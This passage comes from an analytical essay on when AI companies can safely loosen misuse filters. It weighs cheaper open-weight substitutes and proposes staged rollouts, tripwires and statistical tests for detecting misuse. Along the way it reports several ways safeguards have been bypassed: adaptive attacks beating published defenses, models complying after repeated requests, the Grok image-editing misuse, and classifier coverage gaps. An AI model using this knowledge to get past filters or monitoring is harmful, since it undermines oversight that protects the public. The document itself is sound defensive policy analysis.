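If using the open model costs $100, the people asking for looser filters are right. If it costs $500, 200 attackers use the open model while the closed one is strict, and 500 use the closed model once it is looser. The company would see misuse of its model rise from zero to 500 attackers, although total misuse would rise by only 300. A substitute therefore reduces the harm from loosening a filter, often by a lot, but removes it only when the substitute is at least as cheap as the loosened model.

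The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, that the best open models perform about as well at cyberattacks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these attacks as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

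Open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at one of the simulated networks cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but it complied after they asked again a few times.

The argument for relaxing defenses is strong for hacking skills that closed models had a year ago, because a filter that stops people from using Opus 4.5 for such work mostly sends attackers to GLM-5.2. Anthropic's decision to let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities is also easier to defend, since the company's comparison had found that Kimi K2.7 could spot the flaws described in the Amazon report.

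The argument is much weaker for the newest skills. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimates don't predict when open models will make the same jump. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later test by AISI and its American counterpart found that the open model Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with exploits and attacks, so once open models catch up, they will probably provide today's best skills with few safeguards.

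A filter on a new skill therefore gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. Suppose it prevents 450 successful attacks a month, and open models match the skill after six months. Removing the filter at launch would allow 2,700 attacks it would have prevented, while removing it after five months would allow 450. So the age of a skill is a better reason to loosen a filter than a low count of misuse. But AISI's estimates are averages over many tasks, so a company would have to check the particular skill it wanted to unblock.

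The estimates also cover only cyberattacks, and AISI says they don't carry over to other abilities, so they don't support the claim that open models make a biology filter pointless. For harassment, Grok far outproduced the specialist sites that already existed, which is a reason not to rely on the existence of substitutes at all. If a substitute takes more effort or people haven't heard of it, weakening a defense can still lead to a lot of new misuse.

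### The nine cases compared

Grok is the only case in which many new attackers visibly arrived, and there the attack took almost no effort and got constant publicity. Zhipu's move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of attackers comparing how much effort each target takes, though it shows people leaving a strong defense rather than returning to a weak one. In most of the other cases the response is unknown because the company kept the safeguard, few people knew about the change, or nobody has published what happened next.

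| Case | Likely cause of the low rate | Attackers' gain | Publicity | Substitutes | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve published defenses | Fixed tests used old attacks | Prizes and research results | Most designs public | Not relevant in a test | Adaptive attacks beat most defenses over 90% of the time |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Bypasses take many hours; probably few people want weapons | Extreme, for very few people | Public challenge and rewards | Models with weaker filters | Red-teamers found bypasses; response of real attackers unknown |
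| Prompt injection on the web | Little to steal from most agents so far | Small, but growing with agents' access | Techniques widely known | Phishing and ordinary fraud | Google saw 32% growth in three months, from an unstated base |
| Misuse reports on Fable and Mythos | Safeguards, restricted access, short time on the market, selective reporting | High for spies, criminals and rival companies | Strictness well known | Older Claude models and other companies' models | Zhipu moved to models with weaker safeguards |
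| Contractors without biology filters | Few would-be misusers, or few who knew of the gap | Unknown | None | Other models | No clear biological misuse found |
| Grok's image editing | Before the launch, more effort and few public examples | Amusement, attention, harassment | Very high | Specialist sites and apps | Fourteenfold rise in all images in nine days |
| Fable 5's looser filters | Remaining filters and monitoring | High for skilled hackers; low for the newly allowed biology | Company announcements | Open models for older cyber skills | None published |
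| ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions | Severe distress is rare among users | Mostly none, as people want comfort | High | Other chatbots | Unknown for adults; adult mode never launched |
| Looser safeguards for verified users | Vetting, and fear of losing access | High, for help that others can't get | Programs public, access limited | Jailbreaks and open models | No misuse reported by the companies |

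## Relaxing a safeguard in stages and restoring it

A company can't tell from its traffic how attackers will respond to a weaker filter, so it will learn part of the answer only by weakening the filter. It can limit the harm by starting with a few users and setting tripwires beforehand. A tripwire is a measurement with a threshold, and the safeguard is restored if the measurement crosses it. The table gives one procedure that combines published proposals with things companies already do. None of the companies in the nine cases has shown that it followed every step.

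| Step | Who has done it |
|---|---|
| State the claim that would justify relaxing | OpenAI and Anthropic argue for their safeguards at launch; doing so in full for a relaxation is mostly a proposal |
| Have adaptive attackers test the weakened version | Anthropic, for its September 2026 cybersecurity filter |
| Relax for a limited group | OpenAI and Anthropic, for verified users; a randomized group is a proposal |
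| Keep logging and later review of conversations switched on | Both companies, with gaps |
| Fix tripwires in advance | Mostly a proposal; Anthropic has published signals it watches, but few thresholds |
| Widen or restore | Anthropic has loosened filters in steps and tightened one after a bypass, but not because of a published tripwire |

### Stating the claim

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first turn their policies into requirements they can test. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, and the developer states which attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. The paper also recommends that outsiders gather or check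 some of the evidence.

The institute wrote these steps for safeguards in general, but they work well for relaxing one. If the old filter had to stop a novice from getting help with a weapon, the company should show that the looser one still does, or admit that it is accepting more risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. The first is based on evidence that the model isn't capable of helping an attacker much, and the second on evidence that safeguards control what it can do. Even if the rate of misuse is low, a company that uses the first kind to drop a filter has to test the model with no safeguards. If it relies on its other safeguards instead, it has to attack them with the filter loosened.

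The claim also needs a point of comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures the help a model gives novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used 2023 in its report on its weapons safeguards. With a fixed year, a company can't call its model's help harmless just because a rival now offers the same help, so companies are less likely to loosen their filters one after another. But according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

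Companies' published arguments are incomplete even for launches. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have decent evidence that their biology safeguards are robust, but not a full safety case.

### From red-team effort to estimated risk

Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer could build such a case. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the guarded model to answer them, in any order and wording, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

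Account bans would distort this measurement, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore lets red-teamers keep their accounts, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then treats the safeguards as a delay. An attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but later:

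days needed = days of work with an unguarded model + days spent evading safeguards

Some attackers give up before then. In a simplified version of the model,

successes per year = attempts × share who persist long enough × chance of success for those who do

Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt requires 60 answers and can use two a day, so it takes 30 days, and 20% of completed attempts succeed. Without the AI model, there would be 0.2 successes a year.

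| | No safeguards | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days spent evading safeguards | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Days needed in total | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Novices who persist that long | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| Successes per year | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Successes the AI model adds | 3.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

If the company accepts at most one added success a year, the strict filter passes and the looser one fails. Multiplying the number of added successes by the damage each one does gives the expected harm. The company can also use its limit to set a tripwire. If 12% of novices would persist for 55 days, the model adds exactly one success a year when evasion takes 25 days, so the company should restore the filter if red-teamers evade it in less than 25 days.

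The estimate depends on the quality of the red team. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to give red-teamers at least as much information as real attackers would have, pay them well for successful attacks, and hire nobody who owns shares in the company. When testing a relaxation, the company should also assign red-teamers at random to the old or new filter, because someone who has already beaten the strict filter would have a head start on the looser one and make it look weaker than it is.

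Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. Nobody knows what share of would-be weapon makers would persist for 70 days. If it were 10% instead of 5%, the strict filter would allow one success a year instead of half of one. The model also holds the number of attempts fixed. If news of the looser filter doubled attempts, there would be 5 successes a year instead of 2.5. The model is probably more useful for comparing two filters than for estimating absolute risk. In this example, the looser filter allows five times as many successes as the strict one, whatever the number of attempts and the chance of success, as long as both are the same for the two filters.

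### Starting with a small group

OpenAI and Anthropic already try looser settings on small groups, but they choose verified users, who are a poor guide to the public. A company could instead start with its own staff, then add a small share of the public, and only then include everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar stages for new models, which move from isolated research to employee use and then to outside release, with a required safety review before each move. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a company relaxing a safeguard could do the same kind of review between stages.

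A random sample of accounts would resemble the public more closely, and the remaining accounts would give the company a comparison over the same weeks. If a new jailbreak spreads online during the trial, misuse may rise in both groups, so the company won't attribute the whole rise to the looser filter. Assigning whole organizations or payment methods to a group, instead of single accounts, would make it a little harder for attackers with many accounts to find the looser filter.

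### Knowing what the monitors catch

Before the trial starts, the company needs to know what share of misuse its monitors catch and whether relaxing the safeguard will change that share. If the filter also does the logging, the company can keep the old version running without letting it block requests. The log would include every request that the old filter would have blocked and the new one let through, and staff could read a sample. Anthropic has run new classifiers on real traffic in this way before deploying them, so running an old one after replacing it should be feasible.

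The share of attackers that monitoring catches is easier to measure when the attackers are known. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run its monitoring classifiers on the system it gives participants in its bug bounty, which pays for reported jailbreaks. This would show how often monitoring identifies people who get past the defenses. If 40 participants got through and the monitors flagged 30 of them, the company would estimate that it catches 75%. With so few people, the true share could be from about 59% to 87%, and real attackers may hide better than people trying to claim a reward.

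Monitoring also has to cover every route to the model. In the same 2025 report, Anthropic said it would keep an inventory of where its safeguards ran and test them for consistency across its products. At the time, its classifiers were already not running on contractor traffic, a gap that lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web. An inventory records what staff believe about each route, and they may be wrong. If Anthropic had tested every route daily with a few harmless requests that should trigger the classifier, it would probably have found the gap within a day or two.

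Anthropic has since expanded its after-the-fact monitoring, which now covers most internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company has also asked outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

### How long a count takes to show a change

Suppose that a company's monitors catch every successful misuse and have been finding 2 a month. The company loosens the filter and the true rate doubles to 4. One month with 4 cases would prove little, because a steady average of 2 produces 4 or more in about one month out of seven. If cases occur independently and average *m* per period, the Poisson distribution gives

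chance of exactly *k* cases = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

Over five months, the old rate produces 10 cases on average and the new rate 20. The company could decide in advance to restore the filter if it finds 16 or more. At the old rate, it would have a 4.9% chance of reaching 16 by luck. At the new rate, it would have an 84% chance of reaching 16 and catching the change. Statisticians call the 84% the power of the test, and they usually want at least 80%. With only four months of data, the company couldn't reach 80% power while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

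During those five months, attackers would succeed about 10 more times than under the old filter. If the monitors caught only half the cases, the company would see a rise from 1 to 2 a month. The same test would then take ten months, and attackers would succeed about 20 more times.

A smaller trial group doesn't reduce the number of extra successes during the test. If 5% of users get the looser filter and misuse is spread evenly, the old rate in that group is one case every ten months. The test would take 100 months, and by the end the group would still have produced about 10 extra successes. A small group does limit the harm from a large increase, which shows up much sooner. If misuse among all users rose tenfold, to 20 cases a month, the company would have about an 84% chance of finding at least 3 cases in the first week, compared with about 1% at the old rate.

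If loosening the filter also halved the share of cases caught, the count would stay at 2 a month however long the company waited.

The company could check every month instead of waiting five months, and restore the filter after any month with too many cases. The table assumes that the monitors catch everything.

| Cases in a month that restore the filter | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of catching a doubling within five months |
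|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 84% | 98% |
| 5 or more | 48% | 90% |
| 6 or more | 18% | 70% |
| 7 or more | 5% | 44% |

The right row depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed increase. If restoring the filter means two weeks of extra complaints while staff read the cases, a company could accept a false alarm every other year and choose the 5-case row. It should choose before the trial, because someone who has already announced the relaxation will find reasons to dismiss a month with 5 cases.

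Crude tripwires can work when the change is large. A tripwire set at three times Grok's earlier daily average of images would almost certainly have gone off within days of Musk's post, whereas X took more than a week to impose its first limit.

### Choosing what to measure

Confirmed successful attacks are the closest measure of harm, but a company can count them only after harm has happened. Several other measurements can give an earlier warning.

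| Measurement | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | Plentiful, and available within hours | Can stay flat while successes multiply; changes whenever the classifier does |
| Confirmed successes | Closest to actual harm | Slow, and misses what the monitors miss |
| Jailbreaks offered online | Covers attackers who aren't yet using the product | Private sales stay hidden; some offers are fake |
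| Bounty reports | Come from people who are trying to get through | Fall when participants lose interest or can sell a jailbreak for more |
| Expert hours to bypass | Available before release, with no victims | Depends on a few testers and their tools; says nothing about how many people will attack |

For a biology filter, expert hours seem the best main tripwire, since the company can measure them before it releases the looser version. Clymer and colleagues would have the red team keep searching for months after release and let it use any jailbreaks that appear online. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. The price is a useful measurement too, because a jailbreak that used to cost $10,000 and now costs $200 has probably become much easier to find.

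Bounty reports are more informative when the company also tracks how many people are looking for jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers. It calculated that a skilled person who spent 50 hours on a jailbreak would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. If a looser filter cut the work to 10 hours, the same reward would equal $2,600 an hour, and participants would probably notice quickly. Anthropic also planned to track the number of active participants and compare its rewards with black-market prices.

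For fraud or harassment, where there are many cases and each does limited harm, confirmed successes can be the main trigger for restoring the filter. Blocked attempts are useful mainly as a reason to investigate. A company that restored the filter whenever any of the five measurements crossed its threshold would get more false alarms. If each measurement had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

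Anthropic's 2025 report comes closest to a published set of tripwires. The policy then in force required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. The report lists the signals Anthropic would watch. In it, Anthropic also promises that if a meaningful change could weaken its argument, a designated official will investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But the report gives few thresholds. The main one is that Anthropic expects effective universal jailbreaks to be public for at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic also calls its possible responses "potential courses of action rather than commitments". When it relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it did not name any result that would make it reverse the change.

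According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the newer version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include classifiers, though a company can loosen a classifier considerably and still have one. Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists three updates to the policy between the end of February and the end of May, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company publishes each change, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

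### Where restoring the safeguard comes too late

A tripwire that counts successful attacks doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose one kind of attack happens once every 20 years under the strict filter and once every 10 years under the looser one. The test that took five months earlier would take 200 years, and the first attack might kill thousands of people. OpenAI pays closest attention to capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It says past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". For these harms, the company has to rely on tests of the model and the filter, and it should keep the strict filter if those tests are inconclusive.

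Restoring a filter also doesn't take back answers that people have already saved. The novice in the earlier example needed 60 answers and used two a day. If the company restored the filter after ten days, a novice who had asked for answers only when they were needed would have 20 and couldn't continue, while one who had collected all 60 on the first day would be unaffected. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain little from asking for more than a fixed number of answers a day. This is reasonable if each answer depends on the results of the last experiment, but not if the attacker mainly needs a good plan.

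The delays also add up:

days exposed = days to notice + days to decide + days to restore

Anthropic allowed up to 30 days for investigation and correction. It expected that adjusting a classifier could often take 1 to 10 days and fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. In an earlier plan, it described changing the model's instructions as a stopgap when it couldn't patch a jailbreak immediately. A company that has just relaxed a filter can respond faster if it kept the old filter running in the background, because it can let that filter block requests again.

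Noticing a problem is likely to be the slowest step in restoring a safeguard. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crosses the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, and the developer allows itself one month to respond. A test that needs five months to detect a doubling would be too slow, although it would probably detect the sudden failure of every safeguard faster. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that take only a few days, since a developer probably couldn't respond in time.

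Some attackers may wait until the filter is loose for everyone. Someone who finds a way to exploit it during a small trial has good reason to hold back, because using the exploit would alert the company while few accounts have the new setting. After the full release, they can use it on a large scale or sell it. A trial with few detected attacks is therefore weaker evidence about patient, skilled attackers than about casual ones. The company should keep its tripwires active after each widening, and it could raise its bounty shortly before the widest release to encourage people to report exploits they have been holding back.

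Commercial pressure may be the most common reason that a company doesn't restore a safeguard. Once customers have built products around a looser filter, tightening it breaks something they pay for. They complain immediately and in large numbers, while the company can't see the misuse that a tighter filter prevents. User protests were enough to make OpenAI bring back GPT-4o after replacing it. Technical difficulty is a smaller obstacle, since Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone when the US government put it under export controls.

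Outside rules could make a tripwire harder to ignore. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks of 12 companies, notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. If a company wrote its tripwires into such a framework, it would have to explain to a regulator why it had ignored one.

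Clymer and colleagues suggest that, before release, developers rehearse their response to a new jailbreak. A developer could also give every relaxation an expiry date. The safeguard would return after 90 days, for example, unless someone outside the product team reviewed the evidence and renewed the relaxation.
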